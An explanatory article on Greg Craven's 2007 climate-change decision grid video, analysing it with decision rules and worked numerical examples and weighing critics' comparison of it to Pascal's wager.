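# Greg Craven's Climate Decision Grid and the Pascal's Wager Objection

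## The 2007 video and its two-by-two grid

Greg Craven's decision grid is an argument for acting on climate change before anyone has settled how dangerous it is. Craven, a high-school science teacher in Oregon, drew the grid on a whiteboard in a 2007 YouTube video that drew millions of views. Its two rows stand for ways the world might be (global warming is a false alarm, or it is real) and its two columns for what people might do about it (take significant action now, or do little or nothing). Craven compared the worst results of each policy and concluded that action was the better bet, whoever turned out to be right about the science. Critics likened this to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that one should bet on God because an infinite gain outweighs any finite stake. Craven reworked the argument in follow-up videos and in a 2009 book, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*

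The strength of the original argument depends mostly on the rule for choosing between the two columns based on the four boxes. Several rules are possible, and they do not always lead to the same choice.

### The teacher and the video

Craven worked as a software engineer before he became a teacher at Central High School in Independence, Oregon. He explained why he made the video in a podcast interview, Point of Inquiry's *Greg Craven* (2009). He thought the American public understood the problem far less well than climate scientists did, and that many people were putting off a decision until science gave them certainty, which it cannot do. He meant the grid to get around this "decision paralysis". Because the argument was visual, he could not get it across in a letter to the editor, or in conversation without drawing it on a napkin. He used the grid with his students, as he told Johnson (2009)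 in *30 Seconds with... Greg Craven*, and YouTube let him show it to everyone else for free.

Craven called the video "The Most Terrifying Video You'll Ever See". It runs for nine minutes and 33 seconds, and The Christian Science Monitor's *A rural teacher with global reach* describes it as "just a guy in a purple T-shirt standing at a whiteboard". According to DeSmog's December 2007 blog post *How it All Ends*, Craven posted the video in June 2007. He told roughly a hundred people about it, including his students. At the end of the video, he asked viewers either to tell him where he had gone wrong or to pass it on.

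Reported view counts vary with the date and with what was counted. DeSmog reported over 3 million views in December 2007 but used the title of Craven's sequel, so the figure could be for either video. That same month, The Christian Science Monitor reported more than 4 million for the two videos combined. Johnson put the original at nearly 7 million in June 2009, and Craven said about 7.5 million that September. Yeo (2015), in *10 of the best YouTube videos on climate change*, counted it among YouTube's biggest climate hits and still put it at almost 7 million, so Craven's figure may have included copies on other channels.

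### The four cells

| | A: significant action now | B: little or no action |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming false | Needless cost; at the extreme, a global depression | No cost and no disaster |
| Global warming true | The same cost, but the world escapes the worst | Economic collapse together with other catastrophes worldwide |

Craven made the upper left cell about as bad as he could. People pay for a precaution they never needed, and the expense causes a global depression. *Time is running out on climate denial* (dana1981, 2014) describes the same cell in more political terms, as draconian regulation that causes a recession. Some sympathetic viewers thought Craven had conceded too much. In Memex's *Thinking about climate change (contd.)*, the technology writer John Naughton understood why Craven had assumed the worst, but expected the spending to create new green industries.

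The upper right cell is the best: nobody spends anything and nothing goes wrong. In the lower left, people pay the same bill as in the upper left but benefit from it. The climate blogger William Connolley complained that this cell did not deserve a happy face because it still includes the financial meltdown. Stoat's *Greg Craven’s viral climate ‘decision grid’ video* (2015), where he made the complaint, is a hostile post with time marks for the main steps. He called the point minor, and a calculation below shows how minor.

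In the last box, at the lower right, the economy also collapses, along with a host of other disasters. Craven said that this future would make Al Gore, whose film *An Inconvenient Truth* had come out the year before, look like "a sissy Pollyanna", according to IEMA (2008), a British professional body for environmental managers that summarised a Canadian television report on the video.

Craven justified this last cell partly by symmetry. He had granted the sceptics their extreme case in the upper left, so he claimed he could assume his own side's extreme case in the lower right. Connolley calls this a trick, since nothing connects the two extremes except that both are very simplistic. Connolley seems right about the logic. Granting the sceptic a depression is a fair way to start a conversation, but it doesn't show how bad unchecked warming would be. The sizes of the two disasters are separate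 questions of fact, and the whole argument depends on comparing them.

At about 5:15 in the video, Craven says that his conclusion would still hold if the grid included the subtleties and intermediate cases it leaves out. At about 7:20 he adds that the disaster could arrive within a decade and so affect the viewers themselves, not only their grandchildren. By then he was openly arguing for one side. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and a lead author of the 2007 reports by the UN's climate panel, told The Christian Science Monitor that Craven "takes off his neutral cap" about two-thirds of the way through. Oppenheimer liked the video and thought it conveyed the idea of risk management very effectively.

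### Rows and columns

Craven saw the public debate over climate change as an argument about the grid's rows, over whether warming is real, whether humans are causing it, and how bad it will be. The physical world determines the row, whatever anyone believes, and people can choose only the column. Because column B contains the catastrophe, he advised avoiding it altogether.

About a minute into the video, he concludes from this that one can decide what to do about global warming without knowing whether it is true. In the Point of Inquiry interview, he recalled claiming that no evidence was necessary, only an admission that one might be wrong. Hardline sceptics and panicked activists could both make that admission, so both could accept the grid. His summary, which IEMA quotes, was that "the risk of not acting far outweighs the risk of acting".

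This is partly right, because a person who refuses to choose until they know which row is true has in practice chosen column B while they wait. But the rows may still matter to the choice, depending on the decision rule.

### Four decision rules

Words like "depression" and "catastrophe" are too loose to test a rule on, so it helps to replace them with letters. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of acting, L the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, and r the share of that loss which action prevents. People who choose column A pay C in both rows, and if the threat is real they also suffer whatever part of the damage their action fails to prevent. The grid of losses is then:

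| Loss | A: significant action now | B: little or no action |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming false | C | 0 |
| Global warming true | C + (1 − r)L | L |

Craven's easiest argument would be that column A dominates column B, meaning that it does at least as well in every row and better in at least one. He could then ignore the rows. But A does worse in the top row, where the threat is false, because action costs C and inaction costs nothing. B does worse in the bottom row as long as action prevents more damage than it costs (rL greater than C). Neither column then dominates the other, so choosing between them requires weighing one row against the other.

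Decision theorists have several rules for doing that, of which three matter here:

- Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities.
- Minimax regret works with shortfalls. The regret of an action in a given row is the gap between its result and the best result available in that row, and one chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.
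- Expected value is the sum of an action's outcomes after one multiplies each by its probability. All the entries here are losses, so one chooses the action with the lower expected loss.

The first two need no probabilities. The third cannot start without them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, acting costs 25 (C), the catastrophe would cost 100 (L), and acting prevents only 40% of that loss (r = 0.4). If the threat is real, people who act lose 25 in costs and 60 in damage they could not prevent, for a total of 85.

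| | Loss from acting | Loss from not acting | Regret from acting | Regret from not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming false | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Global warming true | 85 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Largest figure | 85 | 100 | 25 | 15 |

Under maximin, one should act, because the worst loss from acting is 85, compared with 100 from not acting. But under minimax regret one should not act, because acting has a largest regret of 25, compared with only 15 for not acting. Neither rule uses probabilities, so avoiding probabilities is not enough to reach Craven's conclusion without also choosing the right rule.

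If p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected loss is 25 + 60p from acting and 100p from not acting. The two are equal when 40p = 25, or p = 0.625, so by expected value one should act only if p is higher than that. At a probability of 50%, the expected loss is 55 from acting and 50 from doing nothing. At 80%, the figures are 73 and 80.

The general version takes two lines. Acting has the lower expected loss when

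C + p(1 − r)L < pL

and subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, or

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, here 25/40, or 62.5%. The inequality C < prL requires the cost of acting to be less than the damage it is expected to prevent. The effectiveness of the action, r, matters as much as the size of the catastrophe. If action prevented only a quarter of the damage in this example, the break-even probability would reach 100%, and column B would dominate after all.

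The other two rules can also be restated in terms of the break-even probability. In the grid of losses, maximin favours action when C + (1 − r)L is less than L, which is the case when the break-even probability is below 100%. The largest regret from acting is C and the largest from not acting is rL − C, so minimax regret favours action when the break-even probability is below 50%. Although neither rule requires a probability, on a grid of this shape maximin leads to the same choice as maximising expected value when certain that the threat is real, and minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected value when giving the threat even odds.

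If action works perfectly (r = 1) and the other numbers stay the same, the loss from acting is 25 in either row, and the loss from not acting is 0 or 100. The worst loss is therefore 25 for acting and 100 for not acting, and the largest regrets are 25 and 75 respectively. The break-even probability falls to 25%, and all three rules favour action when p is above it. When p is below 25%, maximin and minimax regret still favour action, but expected loss favours doing nothing. At p = 10%, for example, the expected loss is 25 from acting and 10 from doing nothing.

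Craven's grid is close to this second case, since action succeeds in his lower left cell. If the happy face there literally meant no loss, the break-even probability would fall from 25% to 20%, because the cost would count only if the threat were false. Connolley was right that the cost belongs in the cell and that it changes little with numbers like these. How much of the damage action can prevent matters far more, as the gap between 25% and 62.5% shows.

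### The rule behind the video

Craven's own wording suggests maximin. He told Point of Inquiry that the grid compares the worst that could happen if people mistakenly act with the worst that could happen if they mistakenly don't. This compares the upper left cell with the lower right, C with L, and leaves out the case where people act and the threat is real. If action works perfectly, the omission doesn't matter, because the loss from acting is C in both rows and the comparison is the same as maximin. If action works only partly, the omission makes the case for acting look stronger than it is. In the first example, the comparison would be 25 against 100, but the worst losses are 85 and 100.

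Maximin also fits what he says about intermediate cases. Adding a row for moderate warming, with moderate losses, leaves the worst cell in each column the same, so the verdict cannot change. Under expected value, the new row adds its own losses and takes some of the probability from the other rows, so the verdict may well change.

So the claim that one can choose a column without knowing anything about the rows is correct under maximin, which doesn't use the probability p of a real threat. It fails under expected value, even with the numbers most favourable to action. Suppose a sceptic puts p at 5% and an activist puts it at 90%. Both can admit that they might be wrong, as Craven asked, but then they agree only that p is neither zero nor one. With a break-even probability of 25%, column B still has the lower expected loss by the sceptic's estimate.

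## Early objections and Craven's revised argument, 2007 to 2009

Craven told Point of Inquiry that viewers had "poked a very huge hole" in the video's argument within 24 hours, and he accepted that he needed some evidence about the climate after all. A commenter called Mike raised two early objections under a July 2007 post by the science blogger Bora Zivkovic. Mike fully accepted that global warming was real and dangerous but thought the argument very weak.

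### The smiling face

Mike, like Connolley later, objected to the smiling face in the lower left cell, because people who act pay the cost there too. He went further than Connolley and concluded that doing nothing is the only hope, because column A (acting) guarantees a bad result while column B (doing nothing) at least offers a chance of a good one.

That conclusion follows if each outcome can only be marked with a smile or a frown. Column A gets two frowns and column B gets a smile and a frown, so B dominates. But the frowns represent harms of different sizes, and A is still better in the bottom row. Mike's objection doesn't justify inaction, but it shows that the argument requires at least a rough estimate of how bad each outcome would be.

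Another commenter replied that the depression was the worst possible result of acting, and that the most likely result, shown in the lower left cell, was no depression. The commenter added that adapting to some warming might even pull the economy out of a slump, as the Second World War had done. Mike answered that "Nature does not give us refunds". He argued that acting costs the same whichever row is true, so if the lower left cell has a smile, the upper left should too.

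Mike was right about this. If the reply describes the grid correctly, Craven used a pessimistic estimate of the cost in one row and a likely estimate of the same cost in the other. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose that acting costs 25 at worst and most likely 5, that the disaster costs 100 at worst and most likely 40, and that action works perfectly.

| Estimates used | Act, threat false | Act, threat real | Don't act, threat real | Break-even probability |
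|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the reply | 25 | 5 | 100 | 21% |
| Worst case throughout | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| Most likely throughout | 5 | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |

Mixing the estimates strengthens the case for action only slightly. Using likely figures throughout would have strengthened it more, but only because the cost in this example shrinks faster than the disaster.

In his book, Craven seems to have corrected the smiling face. Reviewing the book for New Humanist, the science writer Simon Singh describes the lower left cell as some short-term economic damage and major long-term benefits to humanity. If the lower right cell already includes the catastrophe as a loss, treating escape from it as a gain in the lower left would count the same thing twice.

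### Any threat will do

Mike's other objection is more serious. He pointed out that the reasoning stays the same if "global warming" is replaced with any piece of nonsense. People must then either act against every alleged disaster of that size, however ridiculous, or work out which row of the grid is more likely, a step Craven had said they could skip.

Other critics offered their own versions in the comments on Futurismic's *Climate change explained through probability and risk*, a January 2008 post about the videos. One imagined drivers stopping every 50 feet to check their tyres because tyres sometimes explode and kill people. Another argued that a lottery ticket costs $1 and might win millions, so anyone who looked only at the four boxes would be a fool not to play.

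The two examples count against different decision rules. Under maximin, the driver should keep stopping, since a delay is better than death, but people should not buy the lottery ticket, since the worst result of playing is losing a dollar and the worst result of not playing is losing nothing. Under minimax regret, they should buy the ticket, because missing the jackpot is a much larger regret than wasting a dollar.

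Expected value deals with both, but only by using probabilities. Suppose an invented monster replaces global warming in the earlier example, where acting costs 25 and prevents a loss of 100. Maximin and minimax regret still favour acting, even if the monster has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing and the expected loss from doing nothing is only 0.0000001. All the other numbers could be the same for a serious threat, so only the probability distinguishes it from the monster.

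Another commenter on Zivkovic's post had already suggested fixing the argument with an expected-value calculation, using costs and probabilities estimated to within an order of magnitude. This commenter thought action was clearly right if the probability of global warming was at least 50%.

### The follow-up videos

By the time Zivkovic posted, Craven had added three videos called "Patching Holes". According to one commenter, the first criticism he answered in them was the comparison with Pascal's wager. Futurismic reported that the original video drew over 7,000 replies, and that Craven then spent four months of his spare time researching the objections and working through them. The result was "How It All Ends", another ten-minute video, with a supporting series of 44 parts that ran for six hours. But Craven remembered eight hours, and *A Heated Debate* (Kern, 2009) reported 78 additional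 videos.

Craven now brought likelihood into the argument. In December 2007, PZ Myers described a video that was evidently the sequel in *A lesson in risk management*, a post on his blog Pharyngula. The opening sounded to him like Pascal's wager, but he told readers to keep watching because Craven later admits that treating the alternatives as equally probable is bogus. A defender of Craven on Futurismic made the same point about the supporting series, which includes seven videos on risk management. According to this defender, Craven discusses the lottery example himself in the series.

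The series also enlarged the grid. A commenter on Myers's post described a version with up to five courses of action, and with rows that depend on whether warming is happening, whether humans are causing it, and whether policies would help, do nothing or make things worse. Each box needs environmental, economic, social, political and public health assessments, which Craven wanted credible scientists and policymakers to provide, not lay people. The question about policies improves the grid because it treats the effectiveness of action (r in the earlier formula) as uncertain and possibly negative. But few people could remember a grid this large, and the original four-box grid had spread partly because it was simple.

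### The book's procedure

Craven's *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2009) returned to the four boxes and gave readers a way to judge the rows for themselves. The first full chapter is subtitled "Or Giant Mutant Space Hamsters". *A glimpse of What's the Worst that Could Happen?*, a preview from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), says the chapter discusses the probabilities and consequences of global warming and of "less likely scenarios", presumably including the hamsters. Like Mike's nonsense, the hamsters fit the grid, and the reason to ignore them is their improbability. John Roeder, a New York teacher who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society (APS) in 2015, confirms that Craven now treated the rows as uncertain but possible to assign probabilities to.

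The procedure starts before that chapter. Craven asks readers to write down what they would have to see to change their minds about global warming, and tells anyone who can't answer that there is no point in reading on. In *The Average Person*, a review on ClimateSight, a blogger who had watched all six hours of the videos answers that they would switch sides if a new discovery led the national science academies, the peer-reviewed journals and the university textbooks to overhaul their account of the climate. This answer depends on what experts agree on rather than on any particular measurement, so it already fits the way Craven goes on to weigh evidence.

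Craven next discusses confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook the rest. He told Point of Inquiry that the chapter on it was probably the most important in the book. He gave the example of someone who sees a van on a street corner and decides that it is always there, having never noticed the days when the corner was empty. He said people can use Google to find evidence for anything, even that the sun goes around the earth, so finding support for a belief shows very little.

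To guard against this, readers draw up a credibility spectrum, a ranking of kinds of source by credibility, before they look at either side's statements. The criteria include expertise, bias and track record. Hot Topic, a New Zealand climate blog, gives Craven's own ranking. Professional societies are at the top, along with organisations whose statements contradict their normal bias. Government reports come next, then university research programmes, properly sourced petitions, think tanks and advocacy groups. Below these are individual professionals, then book authors, and finally individual lay people.

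Readers then place statements from both sides on the spectrum, use the pattern to judge which row is more likely, and fill in the grid. Craven left the last chapter for readers to complete and presented his own answer as a worked example in the chapter before it.

### Why Craven chose column A

The sources at the top of his spectrum overwhelmingly favoured action. They included the US National Academy of Sciences, which had joined other countries' academies in 2005 in calling the threat "clear and increasing". Singh lists the Pentagon and the US Climate Action Partnership among the organisations speaking against their usual bias. The Pentagon had published a study of abrupt climate change in 2003. The partnership, whose members included BP America, Shell and Ford, asked the government in 2007 to impose mandatory limits on its own industries' emissions.

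The sceptics had very little at that level. According to Roeder, this gap and strong statements from the scientific, business and national security communities led Craven to judge global warming far more likely to be true than false. Craven asked himself what the chances were that all these calm professionals were "out to lunch". He voted for "slamming on the brakes", because he could recover from spilling hot coffee on his lap but not from driving off a cliff with his children in the back.

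Craven had also changed his mind about the cost of action, or at least stopped assuming the worst. In a December 2009 review with the same title as the book, the Canadian blogger Milan reports that Craven concluded unnecessary action would probably not do exceptional economic damage. A lower cost and a higher probability both make column A look better.

Craven discussed how much action to take in an appendix, to keep advocacy out of the main text. There he argued for lowering atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million. By Roeder's figures, the level was already 388 when Craven wrote, so slowing its rise would not have been enough. He thought the effort would have to match American mobilisation in the Second World War.

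The 350 target followed the position of James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist whom Craven trusted because mainstream science had tended to catch up with his predictions. But Hansen, as an individual, ranked near the bottom of Craven's spectrum of sources. The academies and oil companies, which ranked much higher, supported significant action, but Craven relied on Hansen for how much was needed. He may have been right to do so, since track record was one of his criteria, but the 350 target had weaker support than column A.

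### From credibility to probability

KC, a commenter on Myers's post who generally admired the videos, identified the main difficulty with this method in December 2007. KC objected that Craven was using the credibility of organisations as a proxy for the probability of the events they warned about, when a credible threat need not be probable. KC would have preferred a probability based on the uncertainty in climate measurements and the errors in climate models.

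Expert warnings should change someone's estimate of the probability by an amount that depends on how much more likely the warnings would be if the threat were real than if it were false. Suppose a sceptic starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If the academies' statement is 20 times as likely if the threat is real, the odds become 20 to 19, or about 51%. That is well above a break-even probability of 25%, so even this sceptic should now favour action. When Craven asks whether the experts are out to lunch, he is informally estimating that factor of 20.

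A second warning of the same strength would take the sceptic to about 95% only if it were independent of the first. The Pentagon and the oil companies presumably relied on much the same research as the academies, so their agreement adds less than it appears to. It still suggests that people with reasons to resist the conclusion had looked at the research and accepted it.

Counting names on the spectrum is even less reliable. The ClimateSight blogger complained that Craven listed about a dozen individual sceptics but only three people on the other side: Hansen, the historian Naomi Oreskes and Al Gore. Craven had filled in the spectrum from the top and felt he had enough by the time he reached individuals, but a reader could easily conclude that most individual scientists were sceptics. The blogger would have added a survey of scientists' opinions.

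The argument also depends on which event the probability describes. The defender on Futurismic cited a 90% figure from the UN's climate panel for "some amount of climate change", but the lower right cell contains a worldwide catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim. If warming is 90% likely and has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 9%. That is below a break-even probability of 25%, so the case for action would depend on how much damage milder warming would do. The Pentagon study, whose subtitle includes the words "Imagining the Unthinkable", is good evidence that an extreme outcome was worth planning for but weak evidence that it was likely. Craven told Point of Inquiry that a civilisation-ending disaster was "a really remote possibility", though less remote than it had once looked.

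KC's alternative has problems too. Most readers could not combine the errors of several climate models, and Craven thought that the models left out feedbacks that scientists did not yet understand well enough to include, so a probability calculated from the models' known errors would miss them. For someone with an evening to spare, asking who is worried and what they risk by admitting it is probably better than attempting the calculation, as long as they treat the answer as a rough estimate.

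### What the revision gave up

Craven dropped the claim that no evidence was necessary. "We do need to use evidence", he told Point of Inquiry, adding that the mistake was to expect certainty from it. According to a New Scientist review quoted in Digital Journal's *Global Warming and a high school science teacher*, the disputed facts "don't actually matter" in Craven's argument. That fits the 2007 video much better than the book, in which readers can leave the technical arguments to others but still have to judge which side is more likely to be right.

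Craven's point that people can act without being sure survives the objections. He compared it to wearing a seat belt, which people do without knowing that they will crash. If the break-even probability is 25%, two people who put the probability at 40% and 90% can agree on column A, but a sceptic who puts it at 5% can't agree with them without first raising that estimate.

The revision also kept the choice between acting now and doing little or nothing. A commenter on Hot Topic objected that a decision made in 2009 need not last a century, since governments could take cautious steps until 2020 and do more if the science became clearer. Others replied that the oceans had already stored up decades of further warming, and that at current rates the world would burn all the carbon it safely could in perhaps 20 years, so waiting ten years would waste half that time.

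Waiting is in effect a third column in the grid. Suppose that acting now costs 25 and prevents all of a loss of 100, while acting later costs the same but prevents only 60. People who wait then lose nothing if the threat is false and 65 if it is real. Acting now is better than waiting only if the probability of the threat is above about 38%, compared with 25% if the alternative is never acting. People who replied on Hot Topic in effect argued that delay would make action much less effective or more expensive, which would lower the 38% threshold.

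Waiting also assumes that people will eventually find out which row they are in, which Milan doubted. If the world acts aggressively and stops the warming, nobody will know for certain how bad it would have been, because there is no second planet for comparison.

### Reception

Critics on each side who read drafts of the book told Craven he had been too fair to the other side. Millions of people saw the original, flawed version of his argument, but the long series of follow-up videos never went viral, and Craven told Point of Inquiry in September 2009 that the book was not selling well.

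Roeder asked in 2015 whether any of it had mobilised people. Craven had cited Hansen's view that the world must stop burning coal by 2030, and had concluded that it needed to be "on a very different track by 2015". By then carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. Americans were burning less coal, but Roeder attributed this to cheap gas from fracking, and producers were getting more oil from tar sands and shale. These trends show that the mobilisation Craven wanted had not happened, but the video could still have persuaded many people without any visible effect on the atmosphere.

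The National Center for Science Education gave Craven an award that same year. But in *This Week on Friday Flicks*, the post announcing the award, Berbeco asked readers whether Craven's question would work on the most fervent deniers, or on adults at all.

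## Whether the grid is a Pascal's wager

The 17th-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal left his argument for betting on God in unfinished notes that mix several versions of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the name traditionally refers to the third version. The first is closer to Craven's 2007 video because neither uses probabilities.

### Pascal's argument

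In the first version of Pascal's wager, reason cannot settle whether God exists, and everyone has to bet one way or the other. People who bet on God gain everything if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong. People who bet against God face misery if he exists and gain nothing if he doesn't. Betting on God therefore dominates. But Pascal immediately imagined someone objecting that he might be staking too much. A religious life means giving up some worldly pleasures, so a believer is worse off than a nonbeliever if there is no God, and betting on God no longer dominates. Similarly, action doesn't dominate in Craven's grid, because it costs money even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

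Pascal answered by comparing expected values. Drawn the way Craven drew his grid, but with gains in the cells instead of losses, the choice looks like this:

| | Wager for God | Wager against God |
|---|---|---|
| God does not exist | a | b |
| God exists | ∞ | c |

The letters a, b and c stand for finite amounts, whatever they are. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering for God is

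p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞

and the expected value of wagering against God is

p × c + (1 − p) × b,

which is finite. The result is the same whether p is a half or one in a billion. Only someone who puts p at exactly zero escapes.

The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie added that the one true church might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods. For every real number, there could be a god who likes contemplating that number best. If each god offers an infinite reward, all the expected values are infinite and the argument gives no reason to prefer one god over another. Some of Pascal's defenders break the tie by betting on the most probable god, using considerations such as tradition or simplicity to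 argue that some gods are more probable than others. This may work, but it requires weighing evidence, which the infinite reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Climate wagers before the video

The comparison with climate policy is at least 15 years older than Craven's video. Orr (1992), in *Pascal's wager and economics in a hotter time*, applied the wager to global warming, and Naomi Oreskes later put his argument into algebra. *On God and Probability*, a blog essay, works through her version. An aggressive climate policy costs C and still leaves some damage, E, if the threat is real. With no policy the damage is V. The policy is worth its cost when

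p > C/(V − E).

V − E is the damage that the policy prevents, so this is the same break-even probability as C/(rL) from Craven's grid. The essay uses it to explain why people who look at the same science disagree about what to do. Someone who values cleaner air and fewer extinctions more than the policy costs has a negative C, and would act even if the climate threat weren't real. Someone who thinks policy can barely affect the climate has a V close to E, so they would want to be nearly certain of the threat before acting, and if C is larger than V − E, they wouldn't act even if they were certain.

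Popular versions of the argument assumed that acting would cost very little. Crouch's *Environmental Wager*, published in Christianity Today in 2005, reported an evangelical scientist's remark that the climate debate was very much like Pascal's wager, and held that "we have little to lose". Gerard Baker later wrote in The Times of London that a mistake would leave us with better energy efficiency and "quite a lot of ugly windmills", though he conceded that the loss of economic activity might be large. A writer for the Acton Institute, an American think tank that combines religion with free-market economics, replied to both that Pascal's reasoning works only for eternal stakes. The writer added that Crouch had ignored the harm that restrictive regulations could do.

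Craven includes the cost of action in his grid by putting a global depression in the upper left cell. He therefore has to show that the disaster is worse than a large cost, while Crouch only had to show that it is worse than almost nothing.

### The charge against Craven

PZ Myers dropped his suspicion of a wager once the sequel turned to likelihoods, but his commenters disagreed. One thought all of Craven's videos were variations on the wager and that he had never dealt with the criticism. Another thought the argument failed because the economic harm from cutting emissions was more certain than the warming. A defender replied that Pascal goes wrong by offering a false choice between Christianity and atheism, with no way to check what Christians say about hell. The defender saw nothing wrong in principle with choosing the least risky path. Someone else described an employer that spends thousands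 of dollars a year backing up its data at a site it hopes never to need, because losing the data would put it out of business.

The defenders have the stronger argument, since companies and households regularly pay to guard against disasters they don't expect. But the employer presumably has some idea of how often data centres burn down and what a backup costs, and Craven doesn't ask for comparable estimates in his first video.

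William Connolley made the most careful comparison in his 2015 post on Stoat, where he wrote "God" over a still from the video and went through the cells. In Pascal's argument, people lose little by believing in a God who doesn't exist, while in Craven's, acting on a false alarm costs a great deal. Believing in a God who does exist brings an infinite reward. In Craven's grid, acting on a real threat brings no reward, and leaves people worse off than if the threat had been false and they had done nothing. Connolley found that only the disaster cell matches, because both arguments treat it as in effect infinitely bad. He still thought the comparison a good one, and concluded that the grid won't persuade anyone to support climate action, since Pascal's wager persuades nobody to believe in God.

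His main complaint was that Craven makes no attempt in the video to estimate the probability of the lower right cell, and so avoids the cost-benefit analysis that the decision needs. Dana Nuccitelli, who had praised the grid in an article as dana1981, admitted that Craven doesn't look at probabilities but thought that they also strongly favoured action. If so, the case for action rests on Nuccitelli's estimate rather than on the grid.

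Connolley also doubted that the lower right cell should contain a catastrophe. Citing the economist Nicholas Stern's figures from memory, he put the damage at 10% to 20% of world output by 2100, which he considered high. He expected people would have time to take emergency measures if things began to look much worse.

Damage on that scale could still justify a lot of action. Suppose unchecked warming would cost 15% of output, and a policy costing 3% would prevent four-fifths of the damage. The policy would then save 12% of output, so the break-even probability is 3/12, or 25%. If the policy cost only 1%, the break-even probability would be about 8%. So a smaller L doesn't necessarily defeat the case for action, but it makes the policy's cost and effectiveness matter much more. Connolley would probably agree, since he said he wasn't arguing for doing nothing.

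He hadn't read Craven's book, which roughly answers his complaint about probability but does less to answer his doubt about the size of the damage. Ranking sources by credibility can show that serious people are worried, but it doesn't estimate the damage as a share of world output.

### Iraq, buttons and coal

The Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes free-market economics, published a longer attack in Mises Daily. *Must We Do Something, Anything, about Global Warming?* treats the grid as a variant of Pascal's wager. The article also dismisses climate science as a politically motivated fraud, but most of its objections to the grid don't depend on whether the science is right.

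One objection is that the grid would have justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its rows would be about whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction instead of whether global warming was real. Nobody could prove that he didn't have them, and asking whether he did would be row thinking, which Craven advised against. An invasion would take money and lives, but the worst case without one was incalculable, so column A, invading, would be the better choice. This is the any-threat objection again, but in this case governments acted on something like this reasoning, and the weapons turned out not to exist.

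Craven's revised argument only partly answers this objection. It now requires readers to look for credible evidence before choosing a column, which rules out invented threats such as monsters and giant hamsters. But a reader who did this in early 2003 would have found American and British government reports asserting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Craven ranks government reports second from the top for credibility. His rule of giving extra weight to sources that speak against their usual bias would have helped, because these governments were arguing for war.

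In the workshop paper *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), the political scientist Rendall uses the same war to show how a decision should take probabilities into account. In the example, a senator thinks there is a 40% chance that Saddam has the weapons and is likely to use them, a 30% chance that he has them but others can deter him, and a 30% chance that he has none. Rendall concludes that the senator should vote against the war, because peace is best in the last two cases, which together have a 60% chance.

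That reasoning is incomplete, as Rendall's next example suggests. A doctor rightly refuses to treat acne with a drug that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient, because the less likely result is so much worse. If an invasion were certain to prevent an attack that otherwise had a 40% chance of happening, expected value would favour invading whenever the attack would do more than two and a half times as much harm as the war. To reject the war, the senator also needs to estimate how bad an attack would be and how badly an invasion could go.

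Mises Daily also objects that people choose between particular plans rather than a general "do something", so the grid should have countless columns, and it doesn't show how much to spend or on what. Doing something could mean that everyone wears a button with a slogan against global warming, which would be cheap and useless, or that everyone drives further to work and burns more coal. Craven would reject the coal plan because it would raise emissions, but that is a reason to reject it only if emissions cause warming. Whether they do is part of the science he said people could leave unsettled.

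This is a good objection, perhaps the best in the article. In the earlier notation, r, the share of the loss that action prevents, is roughly zero for the buttons and negative for the coal. Nobody can fill in the lower left cell without some view about what causes warming, so choosing a column requires knowing something about the rows, even under maximin. Craven's enlarged grid partly answers the objection, and the appendix to his book at least names a target for carbon dioxide. The four-box version still puts every possible policy in a single column. It can show at most that a sufficiently cheap and effective plan would be worth adopting, and someone then has to find one.

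The article also proposes more rows, for warming that is harmless, manageable, or very bad without ending human life, and an expected-value calculation can include them.

### Rival catastrophes

Acting might also cause a disaster. Mises Daily describes two hypothetical cases, one in which carbon legislation somehow makes the climate worse, and one in which the world spends its wealth on a false alarm and has none left when a bigger crisis arrives. If either is taken as the worst case, the same reasoning favours column B.

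Philosophers had found this problem before Craven made his video. In 2002, Neil Manson examined the precautionary principle, which holds roughly that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises his argument. Every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. In the version Manson called the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic, and the mere possibility that the activity causes it is enough to require the remedy. He objected that any remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. Similarly, God might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe in him as a precaution.

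Manson's example, which Rendall repeats, is that cutting emissions could cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist regimes to power and end in nuclear war. Elster (2003), in *Pascal and decision theory*, gives nearly the same example, ending in a nuclear winter that wipes out humanity, and asks what we should do when both models are plausible.

This changes which choice maximin favours. Suppose again that acting costs 25 and fully prevents a loss of 100, but that it could also set off a rival catastrophe with a further loss of 100. The worst result of acting is now a loss of 125, while the worst result of not acting is still a loss of 100, so maximin favours doing nothing, however unlikely the rival catastrophe is.

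Expected value is much less sensitive. Let q be the extra probability of a rival catastrophe that acting creates, and let the rival be as bad as the original, L. Acting has the lower expected loss when C + qL is less than prL, or

p > C/(rL) + q/r.

The break-even probability rises from 25% to 26% if q is 1%, and to 35% if q is 10%. The rival matters in proportion to its probability, so anyone who raises it has to give a reason to think it is likely.

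The nuclear war story has another weakness as an objection to Craven, because it starts with a depression and his lower right cell also contains an economic collapse. If economic ruin tends to lead to war, unchecked warming could lead to war in the same way. So q should count only the additional risk that comes from acting, which could even be negative.

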